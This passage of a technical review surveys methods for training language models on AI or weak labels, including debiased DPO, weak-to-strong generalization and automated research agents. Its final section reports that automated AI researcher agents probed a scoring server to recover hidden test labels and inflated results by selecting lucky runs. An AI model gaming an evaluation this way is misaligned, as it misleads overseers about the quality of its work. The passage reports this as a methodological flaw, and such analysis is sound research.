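He and colleagues also checked whether the Gemma model's growing confidence was justified, and found that its predicted probabilities matched its accuracy better after three rounds than before. This is reassuring about the typical pair, but the model could still be overconfident about one kind of pair, as could a judge corrected only on average. They warn that a poor initial model can produce bad pseudo-labels whose errors then spread, though they expect the threshold to limit this.

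### Learning from answers that nobody compared

A developer often has many single answers, for instance from earlier training data, with no second answer to compare each one with. In *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025) turn such answers into preference data with a method called SSPO. It scores an answer by the average log-probability that the model in training gives to the answer's tokens (roughly, its words). SSPO then finds the cutoff score that misclassifies the fewest winning and losing answers in the trusted pairs. It treats a single answer above the cutoff as the winner against an imaginary answer that scores exactly at the cutoff, and a single answer below the cutoff as the loser.

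Early in training, nearly all the weight is on the trusted pairs. Their weight then declines and can fall as low as their share of the data. In the smallest main test, with 611 trusted pairs and 20,786 single answers, that share is about 3 percent.

Those 611 pairs were 1 percent of the UltraFeedback dataset. With them, SSPO brought a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters to a win rate of 26.7 percent on AlpacaEval 2.0, a test in which GPT-4 Turbo compares responses and the score is adjusted for length. The best competing method reached 18.2 percent with the same pairs and 19.1 percent with ten times as many. On Llama 3 8B, SSPO had no advantage with 1 percent of the dataset, scoring 14.8 percent to SSRM's 14.9. With 10 percent of the dataset, it scored 20.7 percent and the best alternative scored 16.7. SSPO and its closest competitors scored nearly the same on MT-Bench.

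It is unclear how much of the Mistral result comes from better use of preferences. SSPO trained on 20,786 extra answers that DPO and similar methods did not use, so part of its gain may come from having more good text to imitate. One example in the paper suggests this. When asked how to sew on a button, the SSPO model wrote a numbered guide much like one in the extra data. Even the trusted pairs were labeled by an AI, since UltraFeedback's preferences come from GPT-4.

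Lee and colleagues also tested SSPO on a toy problem in which the shortest of ten words should win over the longest. With ten correctly labeled pairs, SSPO was right 84 percent of the time, compared with 76 percent for the best alternative. When they swapped half of the labels at random, SSPO was still right 76 percent of the time with ten pairs, but only 56 percent with 100. They present the 76 percent as robustness to noise, which is doubtful. If half the labels are wrong, they carry no information about which word should win, so the accuracy must come from the unpaired data, the model's initial tendencies or chance.

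The paper addresses the danger that SSPO will reinforce its own mistakes. The schedule that starts with trusted pairs should help, although replacing it with fixed equal weights lowered the Mistral model's score by less than a point at 1 percent. Lee and colleagues also show that the scores of trusted winners and losers move apart during training, so the cutoff separates them better. But training on those pairs would push their scores apart whether or not the pseudo-labels were right. Checking the pseudo-labels would require trusted labels that the method had not used.

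### Correcting the DPO loss

Xia and colleagues measure the bias in the loss and subtract it. For one pair with a given label, the DPO loss is

ℓ = −log σ(β*h*), where *h* = log[π(winner) / π₀(winner)] − log[π(loser) / π₀(loser)].

Here π is a response's probability under the model in training, π₀ is its probability under the frozen starting model, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss is low if training has made the labeled winner more likely relative to the loser. If the AI label and the trusted label differ, the winner under one is the loser under the other, so *h* changes sign.

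The judge labels the trusted pairs too, so each of them has two losses, ℓ(AI) and ℓ(trusted). The debiased loss is

(average of ℓ(AI) over the *N* AI-labeled pairs) − (average of *w* × [ℓ(AI) − ℓ(trusted)] over the *n* trusted pairs).

The weight *w* is the pair's density ratio, which adjusts for the different sources of the trusted and AI-labeled responses. If the weights are exact and there is sufficient overlap, the two-line proof for PPI also applies to any fixed model. The expected ℓ(AI) terms cancel, leaving E[ℓ(trusted)], the expected loss if every pair had a trusted label.

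The version they trained with is not exactly unbiased. They estimated the density ratio *w* with a classifier that tells the two sources of responses apart, then limited it to between 0.8 and 1.25 to keep a few pairs from dominating. Setting *w* to 1 on the summarization task lowered the win rate by only 0.6 points, less than the margin of error, so the weights probably contributed little.

### Training with a biased judge

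The paper's first version, from February 2026, imitated an AI judge by flipping 40 percent of the labels at random. Random flips are an easy test because they favor no particular kind of response. The December 2026 revision used small models as judges and built a bias into each one. The sentiment judge picked whichever movie review came first unless one was clearly more positive. The summarization judge picked the longer summary if the lengths differed by more than 4.5 words. The dialogue judge picked the response it would have been more likely to write, if the difference in likelihood was large enough. The judges agreed with the trusted labels on only 63 to 67 percent of pairs.

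The trusted labels also came from models. Claude Haiku 5.5 supplied them for summarization and dialogue, and a sentiment reward model did so for movie reviews. The experiment therefore measures how well a correction moves a model from one AI's preferences toward another's. This is a fair test of the mathematics, but human annotators are less consistent than a single model.

In the main tests, 20 percent of the pairs had trusted labels. The baseline, ordinary DPO on the mixture, treated all labels as equally reliable. The models were small, with 125 million parameters for sentiment and 1.5 billion for summarization and dialogue. Win rates are against the starting model for sentiment and against responses from the datasets for the other two tasks. The source of the trusted labels also served as the evaluator.

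| Task | Judge's agreement | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO | DPO, all labels trusted | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 63.0% | 83.1% | 86.8% | 89.9% | 55% |
| Summarization | 63.1% | 71.8% | 74.6% | 81.6% | 29% |
| Dialogue | 67.1% | 57.0% | 59.7% | 64.5% | 35% |

The correction helped on every task but closed at most about half of the gap. With random flips, it had closed about three quarters of the gap on the sentiment task, though that test also differed in other ways. Debiased DPO also scored higher than the mixture with a second evaluator, GPT-6 Luna, which was not used in training, on both summarization (74.1 compared with 71.9 percent) and dialogue (55.4 compared with 53.8 percent).

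For summarization, Xia and colleagues varied the share of trusted labels among 14,764 pairs:

| Trusted labels | Number of trusted pairs | DPO, mixed labels | Debiased DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 740 | 67.1% | 69.5% |
| 10% | about 1,480 | 67.9% | 73.4% |
| 20% | about 2,950 | 71.8% | 74.6% |
| 30% | about 4,430 | 72.5% | 76.3% |

Debiased DPO with 10 percent trusted labels did about as well as the mixture with 30 percent, and slightly better with Haiku as the judge. This is the paper's best evidence that the correction makes better use of trusted labels than mixing does.

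The paper's intervals, about one point to either side for summarization, reflect only the choice of test prompts for one trained model. A new run with another random seed could shift the results by more than that. The comparison also lacks a model trained on the trusted pairs alone. If 2,950 trusted pairs would have given 75 percent without any AI labels, the correction would have prevented the harm from a bad judge's labels, but those labels would have added nothing useful.

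### DIPO and its regret bound

DPO assumes that each response has a hidden score and that the difference between two scores determines how often people prefer one response to the other. The paper's other method, DIPO (debiased identity preference optimization), does not make this assumption. It directly estimates how often people would prefer the model's responses to the starting model's, and trains the model to increase that rate. In each step, the model writes new responses, the judge compares them with the starting model's, and DIPO subtracts the judge's bias measured on the trusted pairs. The weights on those pairs change as the model changes.

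The regret is how far the trained model's human-judged win rate falls below that of the best model available to the method. Xia and colleagues prove that its order of magnitude is at most the sum of four terms: the strength of the penalty for drifting from the starting model, a sampling error that shrinks as both sets of comparisons grow, the product of the judge's error and the error in the estimated weights, and the error left by imperfect optimization. Because the third term is a product, the method is doubly robust, like AIPW. The sampling error depends mostly on the smaller set, which is normally the trusted one. Xia and colleagues do not claim that the last term is small when training a neural network.

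The weights are hard to use in practice because, like other density ratios over many steps, each is a product with one factor for each token in the response. DIPO limits them to between 0.8 and 1.25, which departs from the theory. The table gives win rates for the online tests, with IPO as the uncorrected method. DIPO+ adds a term that uses only the trusted labels.

| Method | Summarization, Haiku | Summarization, GPT-6 Luna | Dialogue, Haiku | Dialogue, GPT-6 Luna |
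|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO, mixed labels | 65.6% | 67.7% | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| DIPO | 69.8% | 67.0% | 60.6% | 57.1% |
| DIPO+ | 75.8% | 72.2% | 62.7% | 57.6% |
| IPO, all labels trusted | 78.3% | 77.2% | 63.6% | 59.1% |

DIPO's gains under Haiku did not always appear under GPT-6 Luna. With 30 percent trusted labels on summarization, DIPO scored 63.5 percent under GPT-6 Luna, below the mixture's 68.8 percent. The added term in DIPO+ often helped more than the correction. On the sentiment task, the correction raised the win rate from 70 to 74 percent, and the added term raised it further to 87 percent. Because that term does not use the AI labels, these results make the missing comparison with trusted labels alone more important.

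### A test with human labels

Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Debiased DPO for Diffusion Models*, make that comparison for image generators. They used 5,000 pairs of images from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human preferences, kept the human labels for 1,250 pairs, and had a vision-language model label the rest. The model's labels matched people's 83 percent of the time, but tended to favor a coherent style where people preferred photorealism.

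Their loss has the same form as debiased DPO but doesn't need the density ratio, because the human-labeled pairs are a random sample of all the pairs. The table gives average scores over 15 random seeds on PickScore, an automatic estimate of how much people would like an image. The standard deviations were below 0.02.

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human labels | 21.76 | 22.57 |
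| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, mixed | 21.71 | 22.61 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 AI labels, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human labels | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Mixing in the AI labels without correction hardly changed the score, and slightly lowered it for the older model. Both models scored as well with the corrected labels as they did when trained on 5,000 human labels. On a second dataset, the AI labels agreed with people 93 percent of the time, so there was less bias to remove, and the gain from correction over mixing was within the variation between seeds.

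PickScore somewhat overstates these results because Pham and colleagues also used it to select the 5,000 pairs. They report that the advantage over mixing persisted with randomly selected pairs. About 20 people also compared images from the two models without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, they preferred the corrected model's images 54 percent of the time overall (interval 50.4 to 57.7) and 57 percent of the time for visual quality. They also preferred the images from the model with 5,000 human labels to the corrected model's images 54 percent of the time, so the correction did not fully replace the missing labels.

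According to the paper, a developer can't simply add this correction to SSRM, because SSRM's labeler has trained on the trusted pairs and its measured bias on them would be close to zero. In a test where the image model supplied its own pseudo-labels, the correction raised PickScore only from 21.79 to 21.84. Cross-prediction solves the same problem for estimates, and a developer could adapt it here but would have to train several labelers.

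### Why an unbiased loss can train a bad model

The proof that the debiased loss is unbiased applies to a fixed model and averages over all possible trusted samples. Training instead uses one trusted sample and searches a vast number of models for the one with the lowest loss. If the correction happens to be too large for some kind of response, the search will favor models whose loss is lowered by that error.

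The form of the loss makes this worse. Take a trusted pair on which the labels disagree, and let *m* be β*h* for the response that the trusted label prefers. Then

ℓ(trusted) − ℓ(AI) = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − log(1 + eᵐ) = −*m*.

In ordinary DPO, raising *m* from 5 to 10 lowers the loss on a correctly labeled pair by less than 0.01, so training does little to raise *m* further. In the correction, the same increase lowers the pair's contribution by 5 times the weight, and the contribution has no lower bound. A model with enough parameters to memorize these pairs can keep reducing the loss without learning anything about other pairs.

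Pham and colleagues describe this effect as a change in the training label. When a quarter of the pairs are trusted, the correction multiplies each disagreement between the human and AI labels by four. If the AI label is 1 and the human label is 0, the training target becomes 1 + 4 × (0 − 1) = −3, which is outside the range a preference can take. If 200 of 10,200 pairs were trusted, the target would be −50.

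The correction can also overshoot in small groups of responses. Suppose that in the example with 10,000 pairs, 100 involve a rare kind of answer, such as a refusal, and the judge always picks the longer refusal. The trusted sample should contain about two such pairs, but it could easily contain three in which people chose the shorter one. Each counts 50 times, so the correction removes 150 labels from the longer refusals, which had only 100. Those three trusted labels therefore leave longer refusals with −50 votes, and the loss falls without limit as the model learns to avoid them.

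In the summarization test by Xia and colleagues, the judge disagreed with roughly 1,090 of the 2,950 trusted labels, and with about 270 of the 740 in the smallest sample. Labels that agree contribute nothing to the correction, so only those disagreements steered the 1.5-billion-parameter model away from the judge's bias. The regret bound in the first version of the paper tightens as the judge disagrees less with people, but it loosens as the set of possible models becomes more complex, and it gives no useful number for a network of this size. Limits on training, such as the single pass over the data in the revised experiments, probably did more to prevent memorization.

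Noise in the AI labels can outweigh their benefit even after their bias is removed. When Pham and colleagues replaced the AI labels with ones that were right only half the time, the corrected loss scored 21.65 on PickScore, compared with 21.56 for mixing and 21.76 for the human labels alone. Plain PPI has the same weakness, which PPI++ fixes by lowering λ. Pham and colleagues made a small adjustment of this kind by filling half of each training batch with human-labeled pairs and half with AI-labeled pairs. In PPI++ terms, this lowers λ from 0.75 to 0.5, but regardless of the labels' quality.

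A developer could instead choose λ and the length of training by holding back some trusted pairs and checking the model's preferences on them. This protects against the worst failures but leaves fewer labels for the correction. With 100 pairs held back, measured accuracy is uncertain by about nine points either way, while the gains from debiased DPO in these experiments were mostly two to five points.

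## Training experiments: strong models taught by weak labels

Debiased DPO uses trusted labels to offset errors in AI labels. A capable model might overcome some of those errors without trusted labels, because it has already learned much about the subject from pretraining, its initial training on large amounts of text. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by training large models on labels from much smaller ones. The small models stand in for human supervisors, and the large models stand in for future systems more capable than those supervisors.

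### A weak teacher and a strong student

The experiment has three steps. Researchers train a small model, the teacher, on correct labels and have it label new items. They train a large model, the student, on those weak labels alone. Then they train another copy of the large model on correct labels, which gives a ceiling for how well the student could have done. The result is the performance gap recovered:

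PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher is right 60 percent of the time, the ceiling is 90 percent and the student reaches 75 percent, the PGR is (75 − 60) / (90 − 60), or 0.5. A student that copied all the teacher's answers would score 0.

The experiment needs trusted labels to train the teacher and to calculate the PGR, although the student never trains on them. Burns and colleagues also checked their methods against correct labels many times during development, but they held out their largest model and about half of the language tasks until the end.

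The experiments used models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. On 22 language datasets, covering subjects such as ethics and common sense, the largest students often recovered more than half of the performance gap. On chess puzzles, students could recover more than 40% of the gap when teacher and student were close in size, but almost none of it with the smallest teachers. The third task was to predict which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred, which is what a reward model does. On this task, students usually recovered about a tenth of the gap and almost never more than a fifth.

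Two changes to the training helped on some tasks. The first was a confidence loss, an extra term that rewards the student for being confident in its own answers even when the teacher disagrees. In effect, the student trains toward a mixture of the weak label and its own current answer. If the weak label is "false", the student leans toward "true", and its own answer has a weight of 60 percent, the mixture still favors "true", so training does not make the student switch to the teacher's answer. With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. Smaller students did slightly worse with it than without it, presumably because their own answers were less reliable.

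The second change was to train in steps through two intermediate model sizes, with each model teaching a slightly larger one. This helped on chess, where large gaps between teacher and student had been the problem, but only a little on the language tasks and not at all on the ChatGPT preferences.

Students also got worse if they trained for too long. When the teacher was much weaker, accuracy often peaked before the student had seen all the data once. On the language tasks with a large gap, choosing the stopping point with correct labels gave a PGR about 15 points higher than choosing it with weak labels. The confidence loss reduced that advantage to about 5 points. Burns and colleagues call stopping on correct labels cheating because their setup assumes there are none. A developer who has a few hundred trusted labels can legitimately use them this way at little expense.

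Burns and colleagues point out two ways in which their setup may be too easy. The pretraining text contains many human-level answers to tasks like these, whereas it may contain no examples of superhuman performance. Pretraining also does little to teach a large model how a small model errs, but a future model will probably be very good at predicting what people would say, including their mistakes. Their results are three years old, but *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) still describes weak supervision as typically recovering only part of the gap.

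### Which errors the student copies

Students in these experiments agreed with their teachers more often than the teachers were right, so they must have copied some of the errors. Larger students copied fewer errors, and since 2024 theorists have tried to explain which errors students copy.

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, start from the idea that a mislabeled item often resembles correctly labeled ones. A student that treats similar items alike cannot reproduce the error without also getting the similar items wrong, which would raise its training loss. They call items neighbors if, for example, one is a paraphrase of the other. For a student that always gives neighbors the same answer, they prove, under some further conditions, that

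student's error rate ≤ *d* + α(1 − 1.5*c*),

where α is the teacher's error rate, *d* is how often the student disagrees with the teacher, and *c* measures how widely the correctly labeled items connect to the mislabeled ones. Suppose α and *d* are both 20 percent. If *c* is 0.9, the student is wrong at most 13 percent of the time and has improved on its teacher. If *c* is 0.5, the limit is 25 percent, which guarantees no improvement.

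The test used movie reviews and a very crude teacher. It labeled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", negative if the reverse was true, and otherwise gave no label. The student was a simple classifier built on a pretrained language model's representation of the text. A student that only counted words could have reproduced the rule exactly and learned nothing else. The rule mislabeled 11 percent of the truly negative reviews, and the student mislabeled 4 percent. For the truly positive reviews, the figures were 33 percent for the rule and 35 percent for the student. The measured *c* was 0.85 for the negative reviews and 0.50 for the positive ones, as the theory would suggest. The student also did better than guessing on reviews that contained neither word, with errors of 16 and 29 percent.

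A student can therefore correct some of a teacher's errors and keep others in the same dataset. Telling them apart required correct labels, because measuring *c* requires sorting the items by whether the teacher labeled them correctly.

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove that this need for labels is unavoidable in a simplified setting where the student is linear and minimizes squared error. The student's error is the sum of the error it would have even with perfect labels and the part of the teacher's error that it can represent. It filters out the rest. Suppose two teachers each have a mean squared error of 5, and the student's error with perfect labels is 0.5. If the student can represent only 1 of the first teacher's 5, its error is 1.5, far below the teacher's. If it can represent 4 of the second teacher's 5, its error is 4.5, only slightly below the teacher's.

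Unlabeled data is not enough to tell which case applies. In one of Li and Cai's examples, two different sets of correct answers are compatible with the same teacher labels and the same trained student. Under the first set, the student's error is 4.25 and the teacher's is 3.25, so training made things worse. Under the second, the student's error is 8.25 and the teacher's is 11.25, so the student improved on the teacher. The better of two teachers also changes, with the best weights switching from 5/8 and 3/8 to 3/8 and 5/8.

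The proposed remedy is a trusted sample whose size depends more on the number of teachers than on the size of the student. Choosing how to weight *m* teachers leaves at most *m* − 1 unknown directions to determine from the trusted labels, however large the student is. This result assumes that all the teachers' labels go through the same linear learner with fixed settings, so it does not directly cover a language model whose parameters all change in training.

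These results suggest that developers should worry more about a teacher's consistent errors than its scattered ones. A student tends not to learn scattered errors, because they follow no pattern it can easily represent. A consistent preference for longer answers is simple to represent, so the student will probably learn it. Burns and colleagues tested different kinds of artificial error and found that students improved most on their teachers when the errors were hard to imitate. Weak-to-strong training thus removes much of the random error in proxy labels, but it is least dependable against the proxy bias that a trusted sample measures.

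Other theories identify further limits. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) finds that, in linear regression, a student can filter out the noise in a teacher's labels but is still limited by whatever the teacher is structurally unable to learn. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, study a simple two-layer network in which the student's error can shrink as the square of the teacher's. Halving the teacher's error would then cut the student's to about a quarter, though in other conditions the same student gains less, or nothing. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, link the student's gain to how far its predictions depart from the teacher's. Their analysis also suggests that more confident predictions can help, which fits the success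 of the confidence loss.

More weak labels are not always better. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes a teacher and student that are identical linear models. The student can still beat the teacher, but in many cases only if the number of weak labels lies in a middle range. With too few, the student learns too little, and with too many, it can reproduce the teacher's noise. The paper cites 2025 experiments on language models in which adding teacher-labeled data beyond a certain point eliminated the student's advantage. Longer training can have a similar effect. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a setting in which a student with plenty of data corrects the teacher's labels early on, but further training can undo the correction. In PPI, by contrast, extra proxy labels never make the estimate less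 precise if λ is well chosen.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) trained a strong model to match a small model specialized in mathematics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the strong model's score rose from 38.9 to 54.4 percent, passing the small model's 51.8. But on IFBench, which tests instruction following, its score fell from 26.3 to 25.9, close to the small model's 26.0. The paper interprets this as a sign that the strong model absorbed the small model's limitations, though a drop of 0.4 points is too small to prove it.

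### Weak labels first, good labels second

Burns and colleagues gave the student no correct labels. A developer who can afford some has to decide how to divide the budget between correct and weak labels. Mallen and Belrose tested their weak-then-good training on Llama 3 8B at different budgets, with good labels priced at a dollar each and weak ones at ten cents. The weak labels came from Qwen 1.5 0.5B, which has about a sixteenth as many parameters. The table gives the best split at each budget, averaged over three sets of yes-or-no questions that test common sense and reading comprehension.

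| Budget | Share of labels that should be weak | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $17 | 100% | 60% |
| $65 | 100% | 70% |
| $257 | 90% | 77% |
| $1,025 | 30% | 82% |
| $4,097 | 0% | 87% |

Mallen and Belrose distinguish three budget regimes. With very little money, the developer should buy only weak labels, since the model would learn less from 65 good labels than from 650 weak ones. With a lot of money, the developer should buy only good labels, because they are enough to train the model fully. In between, a mixture works best. The model first trains on weak labels, which provide most of the improvement, until more of them add little. It then improves further by training on the good labels.

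The percentages are shares of labels, so they overstate how much of the money goes to weak ones. At $257, a 90 to 10 split means roughly 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, and the two groups cost about the same. At $1,025, the weak labels take up only about 4 percent of the budget. The exact split also seems to matter little at $1,025, since a version of the method with a confidence loss reached the same 82 percent with 90 percent weak labels.

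Other refinements changed accuracy by a few points. Putting two example questions in the prompt raised it from 70 to 75 percent with a $65 budget, whether the examples had good or weak labels. Another version used the good labels on the items where the model was least certain after the weak stage. This added two points with a $257 budget and nothing with larger ones, and it requires annotators to wait until the weak stage has finished.

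The prices leave out the 8,000 correct labels used to train the weak teacher. At a dollar each, those labels would cost nearly twice the largest budget in the table. The experiment therefore describes a developer who already has a weak labeler, such as an existing model or a pool of crowdworkers, rather than one who must build the labeler from the same trusted labels.

Larger models needed fewer good labels. On questions from MMLU, 256 or even 1,024 good labels did not reliably bring out Llama 3 8B's knowledge, but they brought out most of Llama 3 70B's. GPT-4o mini reached 92 percent accuracy with about ten, the fewest that OpenAI's training service accepted. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, because GPT-4o mini's other training may have made such questions easy for it.

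If the pattern holds, the trusted sample only shows the model which task to perform with knowledge it already has. Ten labels are too few to teach a model science or history, or to measure a bias of a few points. This is encouraging where the model has the knowledge, but all these tasks resemble material that is common in pretraining text, which Mallen and Belrose mention as a limitation.

Robinson, Jegelka and Sra (2020), in *Strength from Weakness*, developed a theory of when weak labels help a model learn more from the same number of good ones. Their method first trains one model to predict the weak labels, then trains a second model on the good labels, with the first model's output as an extra input. The theory describes how fast the remaining error falls as the number of good labels, *n*, grows. The remaining error is the distance from the best result possible with features learned from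 the weak task.

With good labels alone, this error usually falls in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of good labels, so four times as many cut it in half. Adding enough weak labels can bring the rate close to 1/*n*, so that four times as many good labels cut the error to about a quarter. If the weak labels are categories, their number typically has to grow as *n*² to achieve this. A developer who goes from 100 good labels to 400 would then need 16 times as many weak labels. If the weak labels are continuous scores, their number may have to grow as *n*⁴, and the same developer would need 256 times as many.

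The tasks must also be closely related. Roughly, some set of features must predict the weak label perfectly and, together with the item itself, nearly determine the good label. A weak label can meet this condition even if it is systematically wrong. For example, a judge that always gave the opposite of the correct verdict would be as useful as a perfect judge, because the second model would learn from good labels how to use its verdicts.

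Robinson and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. They simulated a careless annotator with a neural network that was right 90 percent of the time. With *n* good labels alone, the error fell as *n* to the power −0.46, close to the theoretical 1/√*n*. When the number of weak labels grew as *n*², the exponent was −0.97, close to 1/*n*, so ten times as many good labels would divide the error by about 9 instead of about 3. When the weak labels had random errors at a similar rate, the exponent was −0.81. With CIFAR-100, they used broad categories such as "trees" as weak labels for narrower ones such as "maple", and the exponent improved from −0.45 to −0.70.

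Both studies train on the trusted labels last, so these labels can override what the model learned from the weak ones. The theory does not explain how a developer could check that the two tasks are related closely enough. In practice, checking this requires holding back some trusted labels for testing.

### Scoring each weak label

A developer can use the trusted labels to decide which weak labels to keep, rather than as training data. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) does this with a small neural network that estimates the chance that a weak label is correct. The network's input is the teacher's last hidden state, the list of numbers inside the model after it has produced its answer. Earlier research had found that these numbers can contain information about whether an answer is right that isn't in the answer itself.

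To train the scorer, the researchers have the teacher answer questions with known answers and mark each response right or wrong. The scorer learns to predict these marks from the hidden state. The teacher then labels new questions without known answers, the scorer rates every label, and the student trains only on the highest-rated labels.

The scorer needs far more correct data than the trusted samples in earlier sections provided. For general-knowledge questions, it learned from about 100,000 labeled questions in MMLU. Uzunoğlu and colleagues also varied the number of labeled chess puzzles. With 100 puzzles, the scorer gave a correct move a higher score than an incorrect one in 76 percent of pairs. This rose to 84 percent with 1,000 puzzles, 89 percent with 10,000 and 96 percent with 50,000.

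The method's main attraction is that these labels can come from a different dataset, though it has to cover the same kind of task. The scorer trained on MMLU reached 92 percent on five other sets of multiple-choice questions. A scorer trained on chess reached only 56 percent on multiple-choice questions, where guessing gives 50.

The table shows accuracy for some of the larger students. All trained students in a row received the same number of items.

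| Task and student | Teacher | Student before training | Randomly chosen weak labels | Highest-scored weak labels | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge, OLMo 2 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |
| General knowledge, Qwen3 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.1% | 87.0% |
| Competition mathematics, Qwen3 8B | 4.3% | 18.9% | 26.0% | 26.6% | 27.4% |
| Chess, OLMo 2 13B | 28.5% | 0% | 38.3% | 41.5% | 54.5% |
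| Chess, Qwen3 14B | 6.9% | 0% | 38.1% | 44.1% | 39.9% |

On general knowledge, the filtered weak labels were about as good as correct ones. On mathematics, they were only 0.6 points better than the unfiltered labels, and on chess the result depended heavily on the model family.

The first row also shows that PGR can be high even when training adds little. With randomly chosen weak labels, OLMo 2 13B has a PGR of 0.83, but it would have scored 0.81 with no training because it was already much better than its teacher. Uzunoğlu and colleagues therefore measure progress from the untrained student. By that measure, the random weak labels recovered 12 percent of the possible gain and the filtered ones 96 percent.

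Qwen3 14B learned chess better from filtered weak labels than from correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles. When the researchers kept the filtered puzzles but replaced the teacher's moves with the official solutions, the student scored 43.6 percent, nearly the same as the 44.1 percent it scored with the teacher's moves. Most of the advantage therefore came from which puzzles the scorer selected. The scorer tended to select easier puzzles, but ease alone does not explain the advantage, because this student scored only 35.9 percent after training on a random set of equally easy puzzles.

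These tests do not measure one risk of selecting labels. If the scorer keeps only labels that resemble known successes, the student trains on few of the hard or unusual cases where a developer most needs guidance. The scorer can also learn only the kinds of error that appear in its labeled data. To recognize subtly insecure code, for example, it would need many examples that experts had already judged correctly.

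Uzunoğlu and colleagues also show how a small trusted sample from the new task can set the cutoff score. Take the trusted items whose weak labels score above a candidate cutoff, and let *n* be their number and *r* the share of them that are wrong. With 95 percent confidence, the error rate among all labels above that cutoff is at most

*r* + √(log 20 / 2*n*).

If 5 percent of 200 such items are wrong, the limit is 13.7 percent. With 600 items and the same error rate, it falls to 10 percent. In the demonstration, allowing at most 10 percent errors kept 16 percent of the weak labels. The formula is valid for one cutoff chosen in advance, so if a developer tries many cutoffs and keeps the best, the limit holds with less than 95 percent confidence.

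### Methods found by automated researchers

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes Anthropic's 2026 attempt to automate the search for better ways to train on weak labels. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 worked on the problem in parallel and shared their findings and code. The teacher was Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the student was Qwen3 4B. The main task was to predict which of two chat replies people preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had found the poorest results.

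Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. They made faster progress when each had a different starting direction, even a vague one. Otherwise, they soon converged on similar ideas.

One of the successful methods, which the agents called "EM posterior", treats the teacher's labels as evidence rather than as answers. Its PGR was 0.78, compared with 0.97 for another method, but it shows clearly how a student can correct its teacher. The untrained student first judges which reply in each pair is better, using several wordings of the question and both orders of the replies, which gives a starting probability for each pair. The method then estimates how often the teacher errs on different kinds of pairs, based on how confident the teacher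 is, how stable the student's preference is across wordings, and whether the two agree.

Bayes' rule combines the two. Suppose the untrained student gives reply A an 80 percent chance of being better, but the teacher prefers B. On pairs like this one, the teacher is estimated to choose A 60 percent of the time when A really is better, and 30 percent of the time when B is. The probability that A is better is then

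(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.7) ≈ 0.70.

The student trains on the label "70 percent A" although the teacher said B. If the teacher were right 95 percent of the time on such pairs, the same calculation would give 17 percent A, and the label would stay close to B. After training, the method repeats the following steps twice. It replaces the student's old predictions with its new ones, estimates the teacher's error rates again, and trains the student on the updated labels.

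The teacher's error rates serve the same purpose here as sensitivity and specificity did in correcting a judge. Those were estimated from a trusted sample, whereas this method chooses the rates that make the teacher's labels most probable, given the student's existing predictions. It works if the student's initial predictions are reasonably good and its errors differ from the teacher's. If both overrate padded answers, the method treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy and assigns more probability to the wrong label.

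Wen and colleagues tested whether two methods that the agents had developed on chat data would carry over to checking mathematics and code, allowing new settings but no changes to the methods. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the better method reached a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the best human-tuned method got about half as much. The second method, which relied on the untrained student's predictions, reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the student worse on code, where those predictions were much less accurate.

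The researchers also tried the label-posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own preference data and training system, but the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. The student's initial preferences were too weak to correct many labels. In the example above, if the student had started at 50 percent instead of 80, the probability for A would have been 36 percent, and the label would have remained B. Wen and colleagues suspect that a better way of asking for the model's preferences would help. Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as the one that scored 0.78. The trial therefore tested one leading method, and the 0.97 result has not had a comparable test on a production model.

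### Scoring against hidden labels

The students in the Anthropic study were trained without correct labels, but the PGR of 0.97 still depended on them. The agents could not see the test labels, but they could submit predictions to a server as often as they liked. The server returned the PGR each time, so the agents learned a little about the hidden labels from every submission.

Some agents used the test score to work out correct answers. An agent can change its answer to a single test question, submit again, and see whether the score rises or falls. For a yes-or-no question, that reveals the correct answer. The agents recovered the labels for the five questions they were least certain about. With enough submissions, the same method would recover the labels for the whole test set.

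Picking the best-scoring model can also inflate results, which is less obvious and requires no such trick. Agents trained the same method with many random seeds, kept the model that scored best, used it to train the next generation, and repeated this. Suppose 100 models are equally good, but each measurement has an independent random error of about one percentage point. The best-scoring model will appear about 2.5 points better than it is. If the teacher and ceiling are ten points apart, luck alone adds 0.25 to the PGR. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that unlimited scoring turned their test set into a validation set, which is used to choose among models rather than to make a final measurement.

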